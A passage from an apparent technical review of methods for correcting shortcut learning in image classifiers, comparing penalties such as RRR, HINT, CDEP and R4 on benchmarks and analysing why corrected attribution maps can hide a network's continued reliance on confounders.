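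This revealed a shortcut in a bone age network that SpRAy had missed. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. Because all hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, and the network could estimate age from the letter's size.

The team also added the words "Clever Hans" to skin lesion images and compared corrections on them. For an EfficientNet, the table gives the share of relevance that the attribution maps placed on the text and the model's accuracy when every test image contained it.

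| Correction | Relevance on the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 30.2% |
| RRR | 24.6% | 65.9% |
| Projective ClArC | 62.5% | 29.8% |
| Augmentative ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% |

Augmentative ClArC improved accuracy the most, although its maps placed slightly more relevance on the text than before. RRR produced much cleaner maps but improved accuracy less. A user who judged the corrections by their maps would have chosen a less accurate one. Augmentative ClArC may improve accuracy despite its maps because the text still contributes to the output, but by a similar amount for every class.

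The cycle can also correct several confounders in turn. The team used RRR to correct a VGG network for skin markings, then plasters, then rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in place so that the old shortcuts would not return. Relevance fell from 18% to 15% on skin markings, from 46% to 16% on plasters and from 24% to 9% on rulers. Accuracy on images with the confounders pasted in improved by only 0.6 to 3.1 points, partly because a pasted object can cover the lesion.

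Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, gave people more help in judging internal features. Their program groups neurons that contribute to predictions in similar ways and shows the outliers to a person. In a melanoma network, the outliers included neurons that responded to rulers and to a blue tint. An outlier may also be a valid but rare sign of disease, so a medical expert has to judge each one. As with SpRAy, a dominant confounder may not appear as an outlier.

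A single neuron is often a poor unit for correction because several neurons may represent the same confounder, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Directions were generally better than the best single neuron at finding images with a known confounder. The program ranks images by $v^\top a$, a person checks the highest-scoring ones, and the program recalculates the direction from the corrected labels. This process found rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time, may separate concepts better, but the team left them for future work.

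To limit the damage to valid features, the researchers also tested reactive projection, which edits an image's activations only if the confounder seems to be present. They had planted the confounders, so this experiment tests how well the confounders are removed, not a person's judgement. The table gives a ResNet's accuracy after the correction.

| Task and confounder | Without the confounder | With the confounder in every image |
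|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black microscope border | 87% | 60% |
| Digestive tract images, timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest radiographs, brightness | 81% | 76% |

The correction left gaps of 5 points on two tasks and 27 on the lesions. Part of a gap may come from image information that the confounder hides, but the lesion network probably still relied on the border.

### When a concept carries more than its name

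The main objection to correcting concepts is leakage, where a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a network has separate scores for "large cube" and "gray", and the user penalizes it for using "gray". If the cube score is 0.95 for gray cubes and 0.85 for other cubes, the network can still detect gray cubes by checking whether this score exceeds 0.9. Its explanation would include only "large cube", and the penalty would be zero. When the concepts and the classifier train together, training encourages this encoding because it helps predict the label.

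Rounding the scores removes this code, since 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1. Stammer and colleagues did this for shape, size and colour by keeping only the most likely value of each, though for simplicity rather than to prevent leakage. Rounding also stops the class labels from shaping these scores, because small changes to a score no longer affect the prediction. But a rounded score can still leak information through its errors. If the detector misses more red cubes than gray ones, a detected cube is more likely to be gray.

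Another reply is to correct the concept as well as its weight. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that labels for a concept do not guarantee that the network recognises it for the right reasons, so they suggest explaining and correcting each concept in the same way as a prediction. But an attribution map for the cube would have the same weakness as the ColorMNIST map, because it would highlight the cube whether or not colour affected the score. They also suggest building complex concepts from simpler ones, such as shape and colour. This narrows the problem, but the network still has to recognise the simplest concepts from pixels. Their similarity penalty catches a rejected concept that returns almost unchanged, but a cube score that depends slightly on colour might not resemble "gray" closely enough to be caught.

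Projecting out a direction does not rely on names, since later layers receive the same value along that direction for every input. But they can still use the confounder if the network also encodes it along other directions in the layer, or in a curved pattern that no single direction captures.

The CLEVR-Hans results do not show how much leakage occurred. When Stammer and colleagues gave the classifier error-free object tables, the corrected version reached nearly perfect test accuracy, so most of the remaining nine-point gap on CLEVR-Hans3 came from errors in the tables. These may have been ordinary recognition errors or may have depended on the confounders. One could test this by changing only the cube's colour in each scene and checking whether the predicted shape, size or material also changes.

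## Comparing the methods and checking that the feedback did the work

Most groups that propose a correction method test it on their own choice of networks and data, so their results are hard to compare. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods under the same conditions. Four penalise attributions to the confounder. RRR uses input gradients, RRR-G uses Grad-CAM maps, RBR uses influence functions and CDEP uses contextual decomposition. HINT rewards attributions to the relevant region, in this study by reducing the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the mask instead of comparing rankings. The sixth method adds counterexamples to the training data.

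Two of the three datasets, Decoy MNIST and its clothing version, Decoy Fashion-MNIST, have the grey corner squares as the confounder. The third, ISIC19, has about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, with coloured patches beside some of the benign ones.

### The wrong-reason score

To compare explanations numerically, Friedrich's team measured how much of the confounder an attribution map highlights. They set the map's negative values to zero and scaled the rest to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a score $e_d$ for each pixel $d$. The wrong-reason score is then

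$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\sum_d M_d\,\mathbf{1}[e_d>\alpha]}{\sum_d M_d},$$

where $M_d$ is 1 on the confounder and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold $\alpha$ is the average pixel value over all the test maps. If 4 of the 16 pixels in a grey square exceed the threshold, the score is 25%. The table gives average results over five runs, with wrong-reason scores for the digits only.

| Method | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME |
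|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

(A follow-up paper gives HINT's input-gradient score as 21.9%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

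The methods differed little on the digits, where all six came close to the 98.8% accuracy that the network reaches when the images have no squares. On the clothing, where the equivalent figure is 89.1%, RRR, RBR and counterexamples restored nearly all the lost accuracy, RRR-G and CDEP restored about two thirds of it, and HINT restored none.

These are best-case figures because Friedrich's team chose each penalty's strength by the model's accuracy on test images in which the square no longer matched the label. Choosing it this way is rarely possible with a newly discovered confounder.

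The scores fell most for the explainer that each penalty used in training. RRR removed the square from the input-gradient maps completely, but LIME still highlighted about a third of it. The network could still have been using the square, or the remainder could be noise in LIME. A score for a network trained without squares would help to distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark does not include one.

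With HINT, the Grad-CAM score for the digits even rose, from 38.7% to 46.8%, although accuracy improved by almost 18 points.

If each penalty mainly cleans one kind of map, combining penalties might clean them all. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tested this on the same two decoy datasets in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*. Combining RRR with RRR-G lowered the digit scores to 0.0% for input gradients and 3.1% for Grad-CAM, but only to 29.6% for LIME. The cleaner maps did not improve accuracy, which was slightly lower than with RRR alone, at 98.1% on the digits and 86.9% on the clothing.

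### Skin lesions and a second confounder

On ISIC19, most of the wrong-reason scores fell, but accuracy did not rise. RRR-G lowered the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy on images without patches stayed at 88.4%. No other method had higher accuracy, and RBR's fell to 80.3%. Friedrich and colleagues still take the lower scores as proof that the corrections were useful.

Their supplementary results give reason to doubt this. They tested each network on two sets with the same malignant images, one with patches in the benign images and one without. The uncorrected network scored 4.6 points higher on the set with patches. Heo and colleagues suggest that benign lesions with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, so some gap could remain even if a network did not use the patches. But a successful correction should narrow it. The gap was 6.1 points with RRR, 14.2 with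 RBR and 3.9 with RRR-G. At best, the corrections only slightly reduced the networks' dependence on the patches.

After RRR had suppressed the patches, the maps showed a second possible confounder, the dark corners of some photographs. Friedrich's team count this as an advantage of the interactive loop, since the user can now correct the corners too. The network may have relied on the corners all along, but there is also a risk that it switched to them once RRR penalized its use of the patches. Ghitu and colleagues name this kind of substitution as a limitation of their R4 method.

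### Incomplete, scarce and late corrections

Real experts make mistakes and have little time, so Friedrich's team also varied the feedback. Incomplete masks covered only half of the correct region. Arbitrary masks marked a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, which contained neither a digit nor a square. Empty masks marked nothing. The table gives the change in test accuracy on the digits, in percentage points, compared with no correction.

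| Method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks | Empty masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +1.8 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +1.5 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +3.5 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Friedrich's team describe incomplete masks as nearly as good as correct ones. On the digits, that is true of four methods, but RRR-G lost about half its benefit and counterexamples lost two thirds. A counterexample made from half a mask leaves the other half of the square visible, and its shade still reveals the label. On the clothing, counterexamples gained 3.4 points with incomplete masks and 29.4 with correct ones.

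On the clothing images, HINT gained 21 points when the masks covered half of each garment but, strangely, nothing when they covered all of it. Its failure with the full masks may therefore be partly due to tuning, and it is weak evidence against rewarding relevant regions in general.

RRR needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to stop the network from relying on the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more. A few examples may be enough here because the squares all look alike. A confounder that varies from image to image would probably need more.

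The team also tested whether the methods can repair a network that has already learned the shortcut, which matters for large models that are too expensive to retrain from scratch. They trained networks for 50 passes through the data without correction and then switched the correction on. All the methods except CDEP and RBR restored the test accuracy. With RRR, accuracy first dropped sharply, probably because the new penalty was suddenly very large.

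### Giving the method wrong feedback

The column for arbitrary masks is the most important in the table. If a correction works because of what the expert knows, it should stop working when the masks are arbitrary. If it still works, the improvement has another cause and the expert's feedback was unnecessary.

CDEP fails this test. It gained 17.8 points from masks on an irrelevant strip of background and 18.2 from correct ones. On the clothing images it gained 12.2 points from the irrelevant masks and 18.4 from the correct ones, so correct masks may have helped more there. With empty masks its gains were smaller than their variation between runs, which suggests that the penalty has to act on some region but that which region hardly matters. Friedrich's team did not find out why. CDEP's gains also did not carry over to Heo and colleagues' comparison, where accuracy on the worse class of sugar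 beet leaves was 54.2% with CDEP and 54.8% without any correction.

RBR fails in a different way, because arbitrary masks lowered its accuracy by 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing, with large differences between runs. Friedrich's team presume that training sometimes left the network guessing. RBR does respond to the masks, but an expert who marks the wrong place could make the network much less accurate. RRR and counterexamples came closest to the ideal, since they gained a lot from correct masks and changed little with arbitrary ones.

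The comparison slightly favours the correct masks, because the team chose the penalty strengths for those masks. Choosing the strength separately for the wrong masks would make the test stricter.

### Random cues in visual question answering

The best-known failure of this kind concerns HINT in its original setting, answering questions about pictures. HINT had raised accuracy by about seven points on VQA-CP, the dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. A related method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), penalises a network if the region that matters most for the right answer matters even more for a wrong one. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with three kinds of wrong guidance: human importance scores reversed so that irrelevant regions counted as relevant, random scores kept fixed,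 and random scores redrawn for each pass through the data.

| Guidance | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human scores | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Reversed scores | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Fixed random scores | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Changing random scores | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

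For each method, all the test results lie within 0.3 points of each other, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Networks trained with human guidance and those trained with wrong guidance were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to general regularisation, meaning the extra loss term stops the network from fitting the training data so closely. Anything that weakens the link a network has learned between questions and their usual answers helps on VQA-CP, whichever region the guidance points to. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, human guidance lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% with both methods.

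To test this explanation, they replaced the guidance with a loss term that contains no information about the picture. It pushes the predicted score $p$ of every possible answer towards zero. If $a$ is the correct score for an answer (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), the combined loss is

$$-a\log p-(1-a)\log(1-p)-\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=a/2$. The network should now give a right answer a score of 0.5 instead of 1. When the team applied this term to just 1% of the training data, test accuracy reached 48.9%, as high as with human guidance. The formula does not fully explain why, since halving every score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. But the result shows that a method can achieve the whole improvement without knowing which regions are relevant.

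The lower training accuracy is weaker evidence. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network that really used the picture would not lose so much training accuracy, but giving up a shortcut also lowers it. Their case depends on the results with random scores.

Guidance from human scores moved the networks' attributions slightly towards the right regions without making the answers more accurate. The team counted how often a correct answer depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. This happened for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR, and more often when the guidance was wrong.

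### When human guidance does better than random guidance

Later studies show that correct guidance can improve accuracy. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four objectives, training the network to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, give uncertain predictions from irrelevant regions alone, assign low attributions to irrelevant regions, and produce attribution maps that match the human ones. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact object masks, this raised accuracy under changed answer patterns from 36.8% to 43.8%. Training with random masks instead lowered it to 33.3%.

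The 10.5-point gap between correct and random masks overstates the benefit of the human masks, because random masks made the network worse. Training on randomly chosen parts of each picture, which needs no human input, reached 39.1%, so the human masks added about 4.7 points. HINT reached only 38.0% in the same experiment, and most of the other earlier methods also failed to beat training on random parts.

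Another possible reason for HINT's failure is that the human scores often pointed to information that the network did not have. These networks receive only a list of objects that an object detector finds in the picture, and the detector may miss the cow that the question is about. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the list contained everything relevant for only 30% of their training questions from GQA, a large dataset of questions about photographs. They added the missing objects to the training data and tested the networks on questions that had complete information and whose answer patterns differed from those in training. HINT lowered accuracy on these questions by 1.1 points before the objects were added and raised it by 1.6 points afterwards. The gain from VisFIS grew from 1.7 points to 6.3.

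These gains are measured against networks without guidance, so they do not rule out a regularising effect, as a comparison with random guidance would. The repair also brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, whose human attention maps are the kind that HINT was designed to use. Still, the study suggests that pointing a network to the right region can help only if its input contains the evidence there, as the colour images of sugar beet leaves also showed.

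### Choosing a method

No ranking holds across all the benchmarks. RBR had the highest accuracy on the decoy digits and the lowest on the skin lesions. The same method can also score differently on the same data when different teams test it, so a lead of a few points in a single paper is a poor reason to choose a method. On the sugar beet leaves, output bounds combined with a gradient penalty reached 80.1% on the worse class when Heo's team tested their own method, and 76.0% when Ghitu and colleagues used it as a baseline for R4.

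The 2025 comparison by Ghitu and colleagues is the broadest update of the older rankings. A version of R4 came first on all six datasets, but which of the three versions did so varied. Random-search R4 led on the lesions, but on the leaves it scored 66.5% with a standard deviation of 29 points. Adv-R4, the search-based version, scored 79.2% on the leaves with less variation, and it scales better to large networks than the certified version. When Ghitu and colleagues moved the masks far from the confounder, performance fell, particularly where the masks were large, which is further evidence that R4 uses the information in the masks.

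In a November 2026 comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel found that changing the images so that models train on the foreground alone raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, while methods that constrain attributions raised it by at most 1.6.

If a mask can separate the confounder from the evidence, it makes sense to try altered or cut-out training images first. RRR is a reasonable second choice and a useful baseline, because it tolerated incomplete masks, needed few of them and worked over a wide range of penalty strengths. However, it was slower than counterexamples and RRR-G in Friedrich's benchmark, where training on the digits took 96 seconds without correction, 178 with counterexamples, 291 with RRR-G, 492 with RRR and 1,009 with RBR. CDEP is hard to recommend until someone explains why it works with the wrong masks.

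With any of these methods, users should train a second network with wrong masks of the same size and compare it with the first on data in which the confounder no longer matches the label. The usual substitutes for such data, ordinary accuracy and scores for which regions a network uses, are not good enough. Ying's team scored about a hundred networks on how well they used relevant regions and ignored irrelevant ones. Adding these scores to ordinary accuracy did not improve predictions of how the networks would perform when the answer patterns changed.

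The control for the sugar beet leaves would be to penalise a random region as large as the background and then repeat the background replacement test. If a network trained this way did about as well as the revised one, the plant physiologist's judgement about the agar would explain little of the improvement.

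## Why a corrected explanation can leave the mechanism unchanged

Suppose that a retrained network's attribution maps no longer mark the source tag. Someone might conclude any of three things from this:

- The explanation changed. On the images the team checked, the explainer gives the tag a score near zero.
- The reliance changed. Adding, removing or altering the tag no longer affects the output on any image the network is likely to meet.
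- The mechanism changed. No internal part of the network computes whether the tag is there.

Let $(s,c)$ be an image with relevant part $s$ and confounder $c$. The network has stopped relying on the confounder if its output satisfies $f(s,c)=f(s,c')$ for every value $c'$ that could occur. Its mechanism has changed in the sense above if the same equation holds for every hidden activation. A network that no longer computes the confounder can't rely on it, and an output that never varies with $c$ has zero gradient with respect to $c$, but neither converse holds.

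*Position* (Karimi, 2026) treats a network as a causal model whose variables are its layers and outputs. In these terms, reliance is about what happens to the output when someone sets the confounder to a new value, and the mechanism is about which variables between the confounder and the output respond.

A network can stop relying on a confounder while still detecting it. If one hidden unit detects agar and the next layer gives that unit a weight of zero, the output no longer depends on agar, but the unit still detects it. RR-ClArC, which penalises a network's response along a confounder's direction, leaves the detector in place by design, since it freezes the layers that detect the confounder and retrains only the later ones. This is harmless while the network only diagnoses leaves. But if someone later retrains the last layers on new data in which agar again matches the label, the network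 could start relying on the detector again. Removing the detector may also be undesirable, since a network may have to recognise agar to find the edge of the leaf. For most scientific purposes, the important question is therefore whether the network relies on the confounder, which a clean map can fail to show in several ways.

### A tag with no gradient

Let $x$ be 0 if a picture has no source tag and 1 if it has one, and suppose that the network's output is

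$$h(x)=3x^2-2x^3 .$$

Then $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$, so the output equals the tag. The derivative $h'(x)=6x(1-x)$ is zero at both values, so an input-gradient penalty, however large its weight, is zero on every training picture, as it was for the earlier rule based on the brightness of the agar. Penalising the gradient of a probability or log-probability calculated from $h$ would not help, because by the chain rule that gradient also contains the factor $h'(x)$.

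Ghitu and colleagues analyse this kind of failure with a Taylor expansion, which separates the effect of the gradient from the effect of changes in the gradient. For removing the tag, the expansion around $x=1$ is

$$h(0)=h(1)-h'(1)+\tfrac12h''(1)-\tfrac16h'''(1)=1-0-3+2=0 .$$

The penalty controls only the term that is already zero. The tag's whole effect comes from the terms after it.

Other explainers give different scores for the tag in a picture that contains it:

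| Explainer | Score for the tag |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 0.1 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion, tag replaced by 0 | 1 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 both recover the tag's full effect. SmoothGrad gives the wrong sign, because the cubic decreases beyond $x=1$.

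A network doesn't need a cubic to behave like this. Two ordinary ReLU units are enough:

$$r(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1.5).$$

This function also rises from 0 to 1, and it is flat within 0.25 of either end, so averaging the gradient over slightly noisy copies would reveal almost nothing. Ghitu and colleagues tried penalising SmoothGrad maps instead of plain gradients. On the sugar beet leaves, accuracy on the worse class was 61.9% with SmoothGrad and 64.8% with plain gradients. With either method, this accuracy varied by more than 20 points between runs.

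These functions prove that a network can rely completely on the tag and still have zero penalty. They don't show how often training produces such a function. But using the tag lowers the cross-entropy, and a function that is flat at the training images can use it without incurring the penalty.

Integrated gradients reveal the tag here, but penalising them may not correct the network. On Heo and colleagues' decoy digits, accuracy on the worst group was 10.5% without correction, 17.6% with a penalty on integrated gradients and 46.2% with a penalty on input gradients. They do not explain the poor result, but integrated gradients can also miss a tag that the network uses. Suppose the output is $f(s,x)=x(2s-1)$, and a picture has both the relevant feature ($s=1$) and the tag ($x=1$). Along the line from the baseline $(0,0)$ to this picture, the gradient with respect to the tag rises steadily from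 −1 to 1 and averages zero. The map therefore gives the relevant feature a score of 1 and the tag a score of 0, although removing the tag would lower the output from 1 to 0. The plain input gradient with respect to the tag is 1 at this picture, so it does reveal the tag in this case.

### Why zero gradients require smoothness

Heo and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns how much a function can vary when its gradient is zero at every training point. They study Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. There are two features, and the second, $x_2$, is the shortcut. The similarity of inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ is

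$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far an input must move along feature $i$ before the function can change much, so large length scales mean a smooth function. The analysis treats $1/\theta_i^2$ as random, with an average of $\alpha/\beta$. It fits the function to the labels and also requires $\partial f/\partial x_2=0$ at every training point, which is the best result a gradient penalty could achieve. The theorem says that changing the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the function:

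$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constants that depend on the data. The only way to make the right-hand side small for every input is to make $\alpha/\beta$ small, which means allowing only very smooth functions.

To see why, suppose that a single training point lies at the origin and has the label 1. The fitted function along the shortcut axis is $e^{-\delta^2/2\theta_2^2}$, where $\delta$ is the change in the shortcut and $\theta_2$ is the length scale. Its gradient at the training point is zero for every length scale. But if the shortcut changes by 1, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.14 with a length scale of 0.5, to 0.61 with a length scale of 1, and to 0.995 with a length scale of 10.

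The theorem is better read as a description of how the change scales than as a strict minimum. If every label were zero, for example, the fitted function would be zero everywhere and the shortcut would have no effect. The theorem's practical relevance also assumes that nobody can smooth a deep network along the confounder alone. Weight decay, the usual tool, also smooths the network's response to the leaf.

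Heo and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where the change in output can grow with the sum of the squared weights. This is because a unit that is switched off at a training image contributes nothing to the gradient there. A larger change to the background can switch the unit on, and the penalty has never constrained its effect on the output.

Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem in two dimensions with a three-layer network that has to separate two classes of points using only the horizontal coordinate, so the ideal boundary consists of vertical lines. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary is almost vertical near the training points but bends elsewhere, so moving a point straight up can change its predicted class. Strong weight decay straightens the boundary. Invariance training with certified bounds produces nearly vertical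 lines without weight decay, and Heo and colleagues prove that its protection depends on how thoroughly training covers the possible values of the shortcut.

The same gap appears on the sugar beet leaves. Ghitu and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much the network's gradients in the background could vary when the background changed. The limit was about 4,000 for the uncorrected network, 4,500 after RRR and 89 after Cert-R4. RRR's small gradients at the training images therefore guaranteed very little about other backgrounds. The figures do not prove that RRR's gradients were unstable, because such limits overestimate the true variation.

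### Background information in the leaf's cells

The penalty in the sugar beet study acted on the last convolutional layer, where each cell stands for a block of the image but its value also depends on pixels outside that block. In the 16-layer VGG network, a cell that stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels receives information from a region of up to 196 by 196 pixels, about three quarters of a standard input image. Pixels near the edge of that region usually have much less influence than those in the middle. Still, *HM* (2022), a paper on outlining objects from few examples, points out that one cell of a late feature map can contain information about both the object and its background.

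For example, let the leaf cell's activation be $s+0.5c$, where $s$ comes from the leaf and $c$ from the agar, and let the background cell's activation be $c$. If the output uses only the leaf cell, the gradient with respect to the background cell is zero, so the penalty is zero and Grad-CAM marks only the leaf. But the output still changes by 0.5 for every unit change in $c$. A penalty on the gradient with respect to the pixels would detect this dependence on the agar.

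Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, measured how much the position of the mask affects accuracy. They trained networks to identify 200 bird species and tested them on pictures of the same birds against unrelated backgrounds. They set the background to zero, either in the image or in a later layer, instead of penalising it. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, after training all its layers.

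| Where the mask acts | Original backgrounds | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| After the last stage | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| After the second-last stage | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| On the image | 90.3% | 87.0% |

Masking the image gained 11 points, while deleting every background cell after the last stage gained only 2. A penalty at that layer is a weaker intervention than deletion, because it only discourages the network from using those cells.

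When Aniraj and colleagues froze the pretrained layers and trained only the classifier, the late mask worked almost as well as the early one (78.0% against 80.1%, compared with 66.0% without a mask). One explanation is that training the earlier layers lets them move background information into the cells that the mask keeps. However, the fully trained networks were also trained for longer and on more varied images, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

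### Moving the tag to another class's score

Most classifiers convert their class scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

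Suppose a network scores "horse" as $s+3t$ and "dog" as 0, where $s$ measures the animal's features and $t$ is 1 if the picture has a source tag. Subtracting $3t$ from both gives scores of $s$ and $-3t$. A map of the horse score now marks only the animal, but the tag still multiplies the odds of "horse" by $e^3$, or about 20. The tag would show up in a map of the dog score.

This trick works only against a penalty on a single class score, such as the one Grad-CAM normally starts from. It doesn't work against RRR, which uses log-probabilities, because adding $g$ doesn't change them. Penalizing the gradients of all the class scores also prevents it, because if none of the scores depends on the tag, neither do their differences. The trick also fails in a network that scores each label separately, without a softmax, because adding $g$ would change the outputs.

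The problem can also produce false alarms. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) discusses features that raise every class's logit equally. Such a feature does not affect the probabilities, but an attribution map of one logit can still mark it strongly. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probabilities or accuracy, not in logits.

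Ordinary networks rarely seem to have arbitrary maps, and Srinivas and Fleuret spend much of their paper trying to explain why. But a penalty on one score creates an incentive to move the network's reliance on a tag to another score, which ordinary training does not.

### A substitute for the confounder

A faithful map can also be falsely reassuring. The network may have stopped using the tag but started relying on another confounder, as may have happened with the dark corners in the skin lesion photographs. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites work in which reducing one shortcut made models rely more on others.

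The earlier linear example shows how large the effect can be. It had a decoy equal to the target $y$ and a real feature equal to $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25. We can add a second decoy, equal to $y$ plus noise of variance 0.1. Before the correction, the first decoy has a weight of 1 and the other features have weights of 0, so the explanation gives an expert no reason to mark the second decoy. A very strong penalty on the first decoy raises the second decoy's weight to 0.67 and the real feature's weight to only 0.27. On new data where the second decoy has the same variance but is unrelated to $y$, the squared error is 1.04, slightly worse than always predicting the average.

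The table summarises which methods are open to each of these failures.

| Failure | Methods it affects | Methods it does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flat near the training images | RRR, RBR, and R4 if its search range is too small | Counterexamples with large enough changes |
| Leaf cells carry background information | Penalties and masks at a deep layer | Input-gradient penalties, counterexamples, masks on the image |
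| Tag moves to another class's score | Penalties on one class score before the softmax | RRR, counterexamples |
| Network uses a substitute confounder | Any method that targets only the original confounder | Masks that cover everything irrelevant |

RBR is in the first row because its penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, even if the influence score is large. HINT isn't in the table because it only rewards relevant regions.

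### When a clean map is better evidence

The explanation still has some value. The inference from explanation to reliance is exact in a linear model. In other models, it holds to the extent that the gradient stays small all the way from one value of the confounder to another, which is the aim of R4. This can be hard to achieve for images. Changing 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each moves the input a distance of about 16, so by the bound given for R4, the gradient would have to stay below 0.006 to guarantee that the output changes by no more than 0.1.

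The data can also help. If some training pictures contained faded tags with $x=0.5$, the cubic rule would have a gradient of 1.5 there, so the penalty would no longer be zero. In this respect, a confounder that varies continuously, like the colour of agar, is easier to penalise than one that is either present or absent.

Using several explainers narrows the gap if their weaknesses differ. Input gradients miss the cubic, integrated gradients miss the product rule, and covering one patch at a time misses a tag that appears twice, because either copy alone preserves the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues found that training on one kind of gradient map improved other gradient-based maps more reliably than it improved occlusion, LIME or SHAP (a method that estimates each part's average contribution). Agreement among gradient-based maps is therefore weak confirmation that the mechanism has changed.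 They interpret their results as an example of Goodhart's law, in which a map's agreement with the expert's mask becomes a poor measure of what the network uses once training optimises that agreement. More generally, attribution maps can change substantially while a model's behaviour changes little.

Masking the image itself gives a much stronger guarantee. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a design in which the first stage processes the whole image and selects regions. The second stage classifies the image from those regions alone, so it cannot use the content of anything outside them. The selection could still carry information, though. If the first stage selected a slightly larger region whenever the image contained a certain background, the second stage could learn to use the region's size.

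Masks are also more trustworthy when they follow from knowledge of what causes the outcome. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack in measurements of how an aluminium sheet deforms. An uncorrected network's maps followed the crack's path, where the measurements often contain errors. Fracture mechanics predicts the stress around a crack tip, so the team used the predicted high-stress region as the target for the maps. For comparison, they trained other networks to mark meaningless corners of the image in their maps.

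They trained ten networks for each target. The deletion score measures how well the prediction holds up as pixels are removed, starting with those the map ranks highest, so a lower score means a more faithful map. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected region as the tip, measured here on the dataset least like the training data.

| Target for the maps | Validation loss | Reliability | Deletion score before and after guidance |
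|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress region, sharp edge | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High-stress region, fading edge | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Bottom right corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Both right corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

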